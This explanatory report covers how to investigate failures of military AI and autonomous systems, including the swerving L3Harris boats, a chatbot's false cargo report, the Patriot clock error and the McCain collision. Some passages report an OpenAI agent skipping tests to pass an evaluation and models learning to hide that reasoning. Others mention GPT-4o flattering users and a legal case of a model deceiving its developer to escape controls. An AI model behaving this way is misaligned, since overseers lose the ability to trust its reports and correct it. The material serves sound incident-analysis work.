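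After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomous software controlled some of the vessels, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The unit is a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and it had acquired some for the tests. It declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause or the cause of the accidents. L3Harris said that it stood behind the safety of its product. The timing suggests that the pause was related to the accidents, but no official has said so, and the pause does not establish that the software was at fault.

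Neither the Navy nor the Defense Innovation Unit appears to have published an investigation report on either accident. Reuters found that the Navy office buying the boats was under review after a series of setbacks and might be restructured or shut. Such a review can change who manages the programme without establishing why a towed boat accelerated.

Pausing a contract can also make a fault harder to diagnose, because the company's engineers move to other paid work and its lawyers have more reason to control what it hands over. If the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software did fail to communicate, as Reuters' unnamed source said, each company may hold records of only its own side of the exchange, and investigators need both sets with their timestamps aligned. An office that pauses a contract can keep a small part of it open to pay for logs and for the engineers who can read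 them.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed a more dangerous near miss from that spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

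The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Commanders treated it like any other report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

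All of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Without the chatbot's records, at least three explanations remain possible: a database entry may have been wrong, the chatbot may have misread a correct entry, or the analyst's question may have suggested the answer. A wrong entry calls for better data, a misreading calls for a better model or a check on its output, and a leading question calls for training for analysts.

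The episode was a near miss, so the department's rules did not require a safety investigation. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original information came from, nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate with unrestricted access. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators did not independently establish either failure, and no inspector general appears to have announced an inquiry.

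The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, errors comparable to the one involving the ship had happened before, and the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. If they are right, catching the next mistake depends on an official happening to become suspicious in time.

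### What to keep in the first days

The first job after any such event is to stop people from changing or deleting evidence. A commander can order this within the hour, before anyone knows whether there will be an inquiry, and the order doesn't commit anyone to paying for one.

Technicians should copy the swerving boat's storage before they restart the boat or install an update. They need the exact version of the steering software, including its learned component, and the settings and mission plan loaded that day. They also need the raw camera and radar data, the commands sent to the boat and the radio logs. A digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, lets them prove later that nobody has altered it. With the raw data and the software version that was running at the time, rather than a later update, engineers can replay the encounter and see whether the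 software would make the boat swerve again.

A chatbot leaves different evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but most of its list fits the cargo-ship case. Investigators would want the analyst's prompts, the documents the chatbot retrieved, both of its outputs, and the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users normally don't see. The paper gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its standing instructions. An investigator with only the user's prompts could not have found the cause.

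Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, so investigators need the settings that control this variation and must ask the question many times to learn how often the error recurs. If a company hosts the model on its own computers, it may replace the model within weeks, so a request to keep the version that produced the error should go out on the first day.

Storage is an obstacle to keeping evidence. If a boat's sensors record 200 megabytes a second, the boat produces 7.2 terabytes in a ten-hour day, and twenty boats would fill about 13,000 terabytes over ninety days. Few commanders would pay to keep all that. If the boat instead overwrites old data continuously and saves only the fifteen minutes before and after an unusual event, each event takes 0.36 terabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. But somebody must decide in advance what counts as unusual, and the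 recorder will miss a fault that nobody thought of. A button that lets the crew save a recording by hand helps capture some of these faults. An expendable drone often destroys its own recording when it crashes, so its ground station should keep at least the commands, the position and the software version.

Investigators should next establish what the operators saw. System logs record what the computer calculated, which may differ from what a person noticed or understood. On the *Vincennes*, the computer showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported it descending. Investigators should save or photograph the displays and ask each operator separately, preferably the same day, what was on the screen and what they thought it meant. They also need the paperwork about the system. The organisational context described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,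 2026) includes design changes after deployment, safeguards and how the system's use was approved. In the boat's case, these records might show that somebody widened its permitted area the day before the swerve.

The contractor holds much of the remaining evidence. The programme office should write to the company on the first day, listing the code, training data, test results and change records it must keep. The navy may have no right to see some of these. The government usually gets broad rights in software it paid to develop and narrower ones in software the company developed with its own money. A right to use something is of little help if the contract never required the company to deliver it. Training data may also include material the company licensed from others or collected for another customer.

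If the company refuses to hand over its training data, a practical compromise is to let a few investigators examine it at the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement, while an outside party holds a sealed copy in case of a dispute. The navy can get better terms by putting data access and an hourly price for diagnostic work in the original contract while companies are still competing for it, because the winner will have far less reason to agree after an accident.

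Secrecy can stop the people who have the evidence from showing it to those who could interpret it. The boat's logs may reveal what its sensors can detect, and the chatbot's may contain intercepts. Officials can remove the secret parts and give the engineers the rest, but the error may have been triggered by something they removed. Naming a few contractor engineers with security clearances before anything goes wrong would avoid weeks of waiting. They could then work on the full record without it leaving a secure system.

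The safety and legal inquiries can share the logs but not confidential testimony. A prompt to an AI system resembles testimony because it may show what the analyst believed or how little they checked. But the analyst typed it before any promise of confidentiality, so it could probably be used to discipline them. An analyst who realises this has a motive to delete the conversation. The commander should therefore have someone outside the unit copy the records before the first interview, and give each inquiry its own copy.

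### A trigger based on potential harm

None of this happens unless someone reports the event. The experiments on near misses give some reason not to leave reporting to the unit's discretion, since people who have just escaped harm often feel reassured. A better rule would base the duty to report on what the fault could have done as well as what it did.

Civilian rules offer partial models. In its *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports*, the Federal Aviation Administration asks participants in certain drone programmes whether an aircraft left its planned path or crossed a geofence, an electronic boundary. These reports are therefore based on the aircraft's behaviour rather than on damage. California's law on advanced AI covers at least one kind of event even if nobody was harmed, when a model deceives its developer to escape controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.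 The main European Union and OECD definitions, by contrast, cover only harm that has happened. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority has already loosened the link between damage and event classification for smaller drones. Under its *Classification of Aviation Event*, investigators need not consider actual damage when classifying events involving some drone categories, unless the operating permit requires it. The rule does not substitute potential harm for actual damage, but it shows that a military safety system can work without assessing the damage from every event.

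An American rule could require a unit to file a short report within 24 hours whenever a system broke one of its operating limits, such as its planned path or minimum distance from people, or whenever a false output reached an order or a strike list. The service safety centre would then assess whether the same fault could credibly kill someone or cause Class A damage in any system that uses the software. Soldiers with a broken scout drone can't judge this because they don't know where else the software is in use, so the programme offices would have to give the centre a list.

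Under this rule, the scout drone, the large drone and the false missile launcher would receive the same potential class. The swerving boat would qualify because it came within a few metres of a crewed launch, and the cargo-ship report would qualify because aircraft took off in response to it.

Not every report has to lead to an investigation, so a large number of reports need not overwhelm investigators. Sidhu and colleagues do warn that automated monitoring already burdens the people who must check its alerts, and that the burden may grow with the systems. Suppose a force makes 500 drone flights a day and one in a hundred breaks a limit. That produces about 1,800 reports a year. At five minutes each, crews would spend about 150 hours writing them, and an analyst who spent half an hour on each would need about 900 hours, roughly half a working year. Many reports would describe the same behaviour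 in the same software version, so the centre could group them and ask for a full diagnosis only of the few groups involving a fault that could kill someone.

Reporting every error is less practical for software that identifies targets. At the 5,000 targets a day that Steckler's official described, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 50 false identifications daily. Analysts would correct most of them at once, and a separate report on each would waste time. The rule therefore covers only those that reach an order or a strike list. The unit can count the others and send the centre a monthly sample, which should be enough to spot an error that is becoming more common.

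Automatic reporting would reduce the work further, but people would still need to report faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Soldiers will report faults only if doing so is quick and carries no penalty. If a safety report could lead to docked pay, they would probably leave the "flying FLIPL" on the shelf again or learn to say nothing. The form should therefore be short and go to the safety centre, and nobody should use it to recover the price of the drone.

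## Finding the cause in a system that has learned its behaviour

Engineers can start diagnosing a fault once someone has reported it and saved the evidence. They reproduce the event, list its possible causes and run tests to distinguish between them. They then map the conditions under which the fault returns, and ask which decisions allowed the system into service with the fault. Engineers who skip the list and start from a favourite explanation can usually find some evidence for it.

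### A lorry mistaken for a rocket launcher

Suppose a surveillance drone films a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes. The drone's image classifier, a learned component that labels objects, mislabels the lorry as a rocket launcher. An analyst accepts the label and adds the lorry to a strike list, but a colleague removes the lorry after noticing the farmyard around it.

The engineers first replay the saved video through the same version of the software. The lorry appears in 40 frames, and during the flight the classifier labelled it a launcher in 31 of them. If the replay produces the same 31 errors, the engineers can repeat the event at will and largely rule out a passing fault in the drone's computer. If the replay produces no errors, the system may still be unsafe, because something differs between the flight and the laboratory. The engineers may have the wrong software version, or the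 drone may have compressed the video before saving it, so that the classifier received a sharper picture during the flight.

Next they write down the rival causes, each with a test that could count against it.

| Possible cause | How it could contribute | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A badly focused camera blurs the pipes into one thick tube | Film the same lorry with a second camera |
| Conventional code | The program that resizes each picture stretches the lorry | Resize the picture correctly by hand and run the classifier again |
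| Learned component | The classifier responds to parallel tubes, which most launchers in its training pictures had | Film the lorry with and without its pipes |
| Interface | The classifier scored "launcher" at 52 per cent and "lorry" at 45, but the screen showed only "launcher" | Show analysts the screen with and without the scores |
| Analysts' training | Nobody taught the analyst when the labels are unreliable | Give the same screen to analysts with and without that training |
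| Conditions of use | The drone flew higher than in any earlier test | Film the lorry from several heights |

Several of these causes may apply at once. The camera, the resizing program or the classifier could explain the wrong label, and the screen and the analyst's training could explain why it reached a strike list. For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the task and the available tools, and "cognitive errors" such as misunderstanding a request. They admit some causes fit more than one category, and advise analysts to choose the one that best suggests a remedy.

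The engineers should also record how sure they are of each cause. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which labels every technical cause "known" or "potential". Such labels would show a commander which causes the team has tested and which it has only listed.

Suppose the error persists with a second camera and correct resizing. The engineers borrow a lorry and film it with and without pipes, at noon and in the early evening, taking 100 frames for each combination. They count how often the classifier labels it a launcher.

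| | Without pipes | With pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1 | 4 |
| Early evening | 3 | 62 |

The pipes and the low sun each have little effect alone, but together they produce an error in most frames. An engineer who had tested the pipes only at noon would have dismissed them as a cause. Engineers therefore have to test suspected causes in combination, which quickly becomes expensive, since six conditions with two settings each make 64 combinations. It is sensible to start with the conditions on the day of the event and change one or two at a time. A real lorry is also better than an edited photograph, because digitally erasing the pipes can leave traces that affect the label.

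### No faulty line to correct

In conventional software, programmers write the rules, so an engineer who can reproduce an error can trace the calculation step by step to the rule that gave the wrong result. An image classifier is usually a neural network, a program that combines the values of a picture's pixels using millions of numbers called weights. A computer, not a programmer, sets these weights during training by repeatedly running labelled pictures through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them.

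The written code only does the multiplying and adding, and it may be correct. The fault lies in the weights, but an engineer can rarely point to one weight that stands for a pipe or a launcher, so reading them all would explain almost nothing about the lorry.

Changing the scene, as the engineers did with the lorry, is often the most dependable way to study a network, because it shows directly that pipes and low sun together raise the error rate. It does not show whether a lorry carrying ladders or telegraph poles would cause the same mistake. Engineers can also produce a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. A bright patch over the pipes would give them a lead, but it would not show whether the network was responding to the pipes' shape, shine or shadow. Some heat maps are also misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues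 randomised the weights of trained networks and found that certain popular methods still drew much the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the networks had learned.

Researchers can also switch off parts of a network and see whether the label changes. If it does, those parts contributed to the error on the pictures tested. They may play a different role with other pictures, and other parts of the network may produce the same error without them.

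To test whether the training data contributed to the fault, the contractor can train new copies of the classifier, some with pictures of pipe-carrying lorries and some without. It needs several copies of each kind because training usually starts from random weights, so two copies trained on the same pictures can behave differently. If only the copies trained without those pictures make the mistake, the gap in the data is very probably part of the cause. This is one of the more convincing tests, but it requires the training data and enough computing power.

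Engineers can often use these methods to establish when an error occurs and which part of a picture causes it, but with a large network they cannot show that they have found every condition that triggers the error.

Even a developer with full access to its own system may only be able to guess at the cause of a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. As Ezell and colleagues recount, it explained that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" when combined. Most military investigators will have less to work with than OpenAI, which had the training data, the earlier versions and its own staff to ask.

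### When retraining hides the fault

The contractor could skip most of this work by adding 500 pictures of pipe-carrying lorries to the training data and retraining the classifier. If the classifier then labels the lorry correctly in all 40 frames, the contractor may have removed the fault. But the classifier may have learned only about irrigation pipes, and would still mistake a lorry carrying telegraph poles for a launcher. Or it may now miss real launchers with tubes that look like pipes. The results on the 40 frames would be the same in all three cases. Engineers would have to film other loads and real launchers to find out which had happened, and they would think to film telegraph poles only if they already suspected that tubes in general were the problem.

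Retraining can also remove the warning sign but leave the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that cheated in a programming evaluation by skipping tests and revealed the plan in its written reasoning. Researchers found that models penalised for such reasoning could learn to hide it and keep misbehaving. An image classifier writes no reasoning, but engineers face a similar problem if they retrain it on the pictures they used to detect the fault, because a pass on those pictures is then weak evidence that the fault is gone. They should keep some pictures out of training and save a copy of the old version to compare with the new one.

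Retraining without explaining the fault can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the developer can test nearly every situation in which people will use the system. A low error rate may then be enough, as it might be for a classifier that sorts photographs of spare parts. A classifier that feeds a strike list meets neither condition, because its mistakes can kill and the enemy is always changing what the drone's camera records.

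### How long was "very long" at Dhahran?

Identifying the conditions under which a fault recurs can prevent harm before a repair is ready. The Patriot's engineers had already corrected the timing error behind the Dhahran failure, but nobody had worked out when it would become dangerous. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, sets out the arithmetic.

The Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to run for only a few hours in one place. To follow a target, its computer predicted where the target would appear next and examined only a small area, called the range gate, around that point. The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second since start-up, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds.

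A binary number can't express one tenth exactly, just as a decimal can't express one third. The computer stored numbers in 24 binary digits and cut off the rest. According to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, this added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds at each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, so the error grew to about 0.34 seconds.

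| Hours running | Clock ticks | Timing error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250 |

The timing errors and distances are GAO's, and the 250 per cent follows by proportion. GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but its text gives 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either way, the computer was searching far from the missile. Officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent.

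Rounding alone does not explain the failure. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the total time since start-up. If both clock readings are wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors nearly cancel when the computer subtracts them. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error would move the predicted position by less than two millimetres.

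Skeel inquired further and learned that programmers had adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles by adding a more accurate way to convert clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had inserted it in only some of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. If Skeel is right, this partial change made a harmless rounding error deadly. His account explains why the errors did not cancel, which GAO's report leaves puzzling, but he does not name his informant and GAO does not mention the partial change.

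The Patriot Project Office received the first warning on 11 February 1991, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. The office confirmed a loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that new software was coming, but it did not specify how many hours counted as very long.

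On 25 February the battery protecting the Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so it had last restarted no later than about the day of that message. It failed to track the Scud that hit the barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day. *Machine Failing* attributes the delay to the correction's low priority, whereas Army officials told GAO that they had needed time to arrange transport in wartime.

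Crews needed to know how many hours a battery could run before it lost its target. Working this out required no new software or transport. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so if it reached 20 per cent after eight hours, it would reach 50 per cent after 20. GAO found that officials never used the Israeli data to make this calculation. If the message had told crews to restart every few hours, each restart would have taken 60 to 90 seconds, and the battery would have been looking in the right place. It is unknown whether this would have saved the soldiers, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

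American commanders had also made the fault harder to find. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and the commanders had declined to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army therefore depended on recordings from Israeli commanders, who had accepted that risk.

The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate, so a single measurement was enough to predict when it would become dangerous. A classifier's error rate may stay low over a wide range of conditions and then jump, so engineers would have to film at many sun heights, distances and angles to map the lorry fault. They might find that nearly all the errors occur when the sun is less than 25 degrees above the horizon and the pipes extend beyond the cab. Analysts could then check labels from those conditions by hand while the investigation continues. If the engineers warned analysts only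 about "difficult light", they would repeat the Project Office's mistake of being too vague.

### Where a causal inquiry stops

Several things could count as the cause at Dhahran. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, tests each candidate by asking whether the failure would still have happened without it, with everything else kept as close as possible to what happened. By this test, the imprecise number format is a cause, and so is the decision to measure time from start-up when the computer could have measured it from, say, the latest radar scan. Correcting either would have prevented the miscalculation. Ladkin concludes that logic alone cannot show which mattered more, so that judgement has to come from software engineering. He wrongly implies that the battery fired and missed, whereas GAO found that it never engaged the Scud, but this does not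 affect his argument.

By the same test, some causes lie outside the computer. The battery would probably have restarted its system in time if the Project Office had said how many hours was too long to run it, or if officials had asked crews how long they ran theirs. An investigator could go back further, to the decision to guard fixed sites in Saudi Arabia with a system built for mobile operations in Europe. Every cause has earlier causes, so someone has to decide where each inquiry stops.

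In 1990 Rasmussen described the "stop rules" that investigators tend to follow, often without realising it. They stop when they run out of evidence, when they reach a familiar kind of failure that seems a sufficient explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. An operator's mistake often ends the search because it is familiar and retraining or replacing the operator seems an obvious fix. These stop rules are habits, unlike a stopping rule, which engineers and funders agree on in advance to determine when an investigation ends or needs more money.

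Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to take investigators past these convenient stopping points. Investigators first establish what happened without judging anyone. They then draw the system's control structure, a diagram of the people, organisations and machines that should have kept it safe, and of the instructions and reports that pass between them. For each part of the structure, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as missing reports, and recommend changes.

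An investigator applying this approach to Dhahran would look beyond the arithmetic error. Crews kept their batteries running because they were guarding fixed sites against missiles that could arrive at any hour. The Project Office assumed that they did not, and apparently no routine report corrected that assumption. One remedy would be for crews to report their running hours to the engineers, which investigators would probably never have thought of while searching for the faulty line of code.

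CAST has its own drawbacks. Investigators need many interviews, including with senior officials who may refuse to talk, and may finish with a long list of contributing factors and no obvious order of importance. They must still decide how far up the organisation to go, and their report should state where they stopped and why. Otherwise, readers may think the investigators found nothing wrong in the programme office when they lacked the money or authority to question it.

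### Two accounts of the McCain collision

On 21 August 2017 the USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed from one station, and the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at another, the lee helm. During the change, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman believed it had failed. Nobody had linked the throttles, so the lee helmsman then slowed only one of the two propellers, and the destroyer turned faster towards the tanker.

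The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) attributed the McCain collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It named poor knowledge of the ship's control console as a major contributing factor, and said that nobody on the bridge watch was properly trained to use it during a steering failure. It also criticised the captain for rejecting advice to post extra crew earlier.

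In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the causes further from the bridge, to the Navy. It found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The board listed the crew's loss of awareness, its failure to follow emergency procedures, and the use of the steering system in backup manual mode as contributing factors. In that mode, one station could take the steering without the other's agreement.

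The two accounts agree on many of the facts. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints the board's findings that the steering system never malfunctioned and that the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing an emergency override button. But the board also criticised the touch-screen design and found that the bridge's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. The crew broke other rules, but they had no adequate instructions for this step.

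The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a software failure. *Machine Failing* describes a narrow definition, under which software fails only when its code does not meet its performance requirements. The Navy relied on this definition when it reported that the system had performed flawlessly. Under this definition, investigators can rule out the software once they know the console did what sailors told it to do, which leaves the sailors as the remaining cause. Under the wider definition of a safety fault, a console that lets a sailor take control of the steering by accident is faulty even if all its code is correct.

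The wider definition also makes the crew's behaviour easier to understand. *Machine Failing* reports that the captain had become used to the backup mode partly because he could not understand some automated functions during sea trials. That mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. In a ProPublica investigation reprinted by gCaptain, the helmsman recalled many functions on the screen that he "had no clue what on earth they did". *Machine Failing* traces these problems to the Navy's 2008 contract for the system, whose developers did not consult the Navy's own specialists in designing equipment for human use. A separate internal Navy review in October 2017 did criticise designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators.

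The remedies an inquiry recommends depend on where it stops tracing the cause. An inquiry that ends with the crew can recommend discipline and training. The NTSB also asked the Navy to keep the system in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, to write the missing instructions and to follow a recognised design standard when modernising such controls. After surveying its crews, the Navy went further and planned to fit physical throttles to every destroyer with the touch-screen version, starting in summer 2020, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

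A narrow definition is even more tempting with a learned component, because people expect it to make some mistakes. Suppose the contract for the drone's classifier required it to label 95 per cent of an agreed set of pictures correctly, and the classifier achieved 96. The contractor can fairly say that the classifier met its requirement and that the analyst should have checked the lorry. Investigators should then ask who chose the test pictures, why none showed a loaded lorry in the early evening, and who decided that the screen would show a single label without its score.

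## Funding the work in stages and deciding when to stop

When the engineers ask for eight weeks and $2 million, the programme office can only agree or refuse. If it agrees, it may not look at the work again until the money is spent. The engineers can make the request easier to accept by dividing it into smaller stages, each funded separately, in which they answer one question by a fixed date.

| Stage | Question | Cost | Answer due | Decision the answer could change |
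|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Does the software swerve again on the saved data? | $0.2 million | End of week 1 | Whether the commander can have the boat back while work continues ashore |
| Bench tests | Does a late radio message or glare from a low sun make the software swerve? | $0.8 million | End of week 4 | Which repair to order, and whether to hold sea trials |
| Sea trials | Does the suspected cause make a real boat swerve? | $1 million | End of week 8 | Whether the fleet needs one repair or two |

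If the engineers cannot fill in the last column for a stage, they should drop or redesign that stage. At the end of week 4, the office should compare the remaining $1 million with what the sea trials could still save, and ignore the first $1 million, which is already spent.

Funding the work in stages can delay it. If each approval takes three weeks, the eight-week investigation takes fourteen, and the contractor may move its engineers to other work during the gaps. The office should therefore decide on each stage before the previous one ends, and approve the cheap early stages together. Stages also give a reluctant funder several chances to stop the work quietly, so the funder should put any refusal in writing and give a reason.

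### What an answer is worth

The office can judge whether a stage is worth its price by estimating the value of information, which is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of acting after seeing the stage's result. An expected cost is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Health economists use this idea to choose medical studies, and *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) applies it to engineering.

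This example returns to the swerving boat, with new invented figures for a whole fleet. The engineers suspect two causes. Cause A, a late radio message, has a probability of 0.7 and would cost $1 million to fix. Cause B, a learned component that mistakes glare for an obstacle, has a probability of 0.3 and would cost $6 million to fix because the contractor must collect new training data. Leaving the true cause unfixed would cost the navy $30 million in accidents.

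| Choice without investigation | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix neither | 30 | $30 million |
| Fix B only | 6 + 0.7 × 30 | $27 million |
| Fix A only | 1 + 0.3 × 30 | $10 million |
| Fix both | 1 + 6 | $7 million |

Without an investigation, the navy should fix both. Suppose the eight weeks of work would identify the true cause 90 per cent of the time.

The probability that the test points to A is 0.66, the sum of 0.63 for correctly identifying A and 0.03 for wrongly identifying A when B is the cause. If the test points to A, the navy fixes only A. This outcome adds $1.56 million to the expected cost (0.66 × $1 million for the repair plus 0.03 × $30 million for errors).

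The test has a 0.34 probability of pointing to B. If it does, there is still about a 21 per cent chance that A is to blame. Fixing B alone would then cost $12.2 million on average, so fixing both is cheaper, at $7 million. This outcome adds 0.34 × $7 million, or $2.38 million, to the expected cost. The total expected cost with the test is $3.94 million, so the test is worth $7 million − $3.94 million = $3.06 million.

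A perfect test would reduce the expected cost to $2.5 million and be worth $4.5 million. *Value of Information* (2017) explains that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the gain from any study. As a quick check, the office can refuse any plan that would cost more than $4.5 million to separate these two causes.

The engineers' test costs $2 million. If the commander values the readiness lost during the eight weeks at $1 million, the full cost is $3 million, and the test is worth only $60,000 more than that. If the commander values it at $2 million, the full cost is $4 million, and the navy would do better to fix both causes at once. The decision therefore depends on the commander's estimate, which may be no more than an impression.

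The commander should therefore write down the estimate and the reasons for it, and the engineers should be able to challenge it. It helps to work out the break-even figure, here $1.06 million, and ask whether losing the boats for eight weeks would cost more or less than that. The commander might compare the figure with the cost of hiring other boats or postponing the exercise.

Other people's estimates can be just as decisive, as the next table shows. Each row changes one figure and leaves the rest alone.

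| Who supplies the estimate | Change | Value of the test | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Lost readiness rises from $1 million to $2 million | $3.06 million | $4 million |
| Engineers | Accuracy of the test falls from 90 to 80 per cent | $1.92 million | $3 million |
| Contractor | Probability of cause A rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | $1.62 million | $3 million |
| Safety centre | Cost of leaving the true cause unfixed rises from $30 million to $60 million | $2.16 million | $3 million |

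Any one of these changes would make the test not worth its cost. A party that wants a particular answer needs to skew only one estimate, and may do so in good faith. All the estimates should go into the same file before anyone calculates the result, and an engineer from outside the programme should review them together.

Funding the work in stages reduces the damage from a bad estimate, because the office can repeat the calculation after each result. Suppose the first week's replay raises the probability of cause A to 0.95. Fixing A alone would then have an expected cost of $2.5 million, and a further test with 90 per cent accuracy would be worth only about $0.5 million. The navy should stop testing and fix A. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the same rule for medicine, where researchers should stop enrolling patients once the expected value of the next group's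 data falls below the cost of collecting it.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

The probabilities are guesses. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) points out that people must choose between sources of data by their estimated value, since the actual value depends on facts they don't yet know. To find out how good a service's guesses are, its safety centre could keep the estimates from every closed case and check whether tests that engineers rated at 90 per cent had been right about nine times in ten.

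An average can also hide how much the possible outcomes differ. *Beyond expected values* (2023) calculates separate values for a positive and a negative result, using the example of disease testing to protect frogs. In the boat's case, a result that points to A saves $4.64 million, but one that points to B saves nothing, because the navy then fixes both causes, as it would have done without the test. The chance of saving nothing is 34 per cent, and a commander who has not been warned of it will probably feel cheated and refuse the next request.

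The true cause may be missing from the list. If there is a 10 per cent chance that neither A nor B is the cause, fixing both still leaves a 10 per cent chance of the $30 million loss, which raises the expected cost of that option from $7 million to $10 million. The calculated value of the test stays about the same, so it doesn't reflect the extra danger. The engineers should include "something else" on every list and give it a probability. If that probability is high, they should spend the next stage looking for other causes.

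Deaths are the hardest thing to account for in this calculation. Fixing both causes removes the fault whichever one is real, but if the navy relies on the test, there is a 3 per cent chance that it wrongly points to A and the fleet sails with the fault still in place. Accepting that risk for a larger average saving may be reasonable if the $30 million represents damaged hulls, but it is much harder to defend if the sum represents the lives of a launch's crew.

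In this example, putting a higher price on deaths makes the test less valuable, because fixing both causes already removes the danger. Once the loss reaches $132 million, the navy should fix both whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Engineers who argue for more diagnosis because lives are at stake may therefore be making a better case for carrying out every plausible repair. Their case for diagnosis is stronger if the cause may be missing from the list, or if retraining the component could introduce new faults, which the example ignores.

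Officials can avoid putting a dollar value on deaths by setting a limit on the probability of a fatal accident and then choosing the cheapest plan that stays within it. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but that choice is visible instead of hidden in a dollar figure.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Engineers also want to know how likely the boat is to fail in a way they have never seen. They can estimate this with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It counts the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once, because a test that keeps producing one-off failures has probably missed others. Suppose that in 200 simulated trips, one kind of failure occurs six times, another four times, and two kinds once each. The estimated chance that the next trip produces a new kind of failure is 2 in 200, or 1 per cent.

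Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the method to reports from people who try software before its release. The result is an upper bound only on average, although they describe it as a conservative one. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was below the true figure in 47 per cent of samples. It also falls to zero whenever no defect has appeared exactly once, even after a short test. They tested it only on artificial data.

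A tester who keeps checking such an estimate and stops when it looks low may just have had a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer an upper limit that remains valid whenever the tester stops. They imagine a gambler who bets on every trial that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler wins a little each time nothing new appears and loses when something does. Testing ends when the winnings are too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

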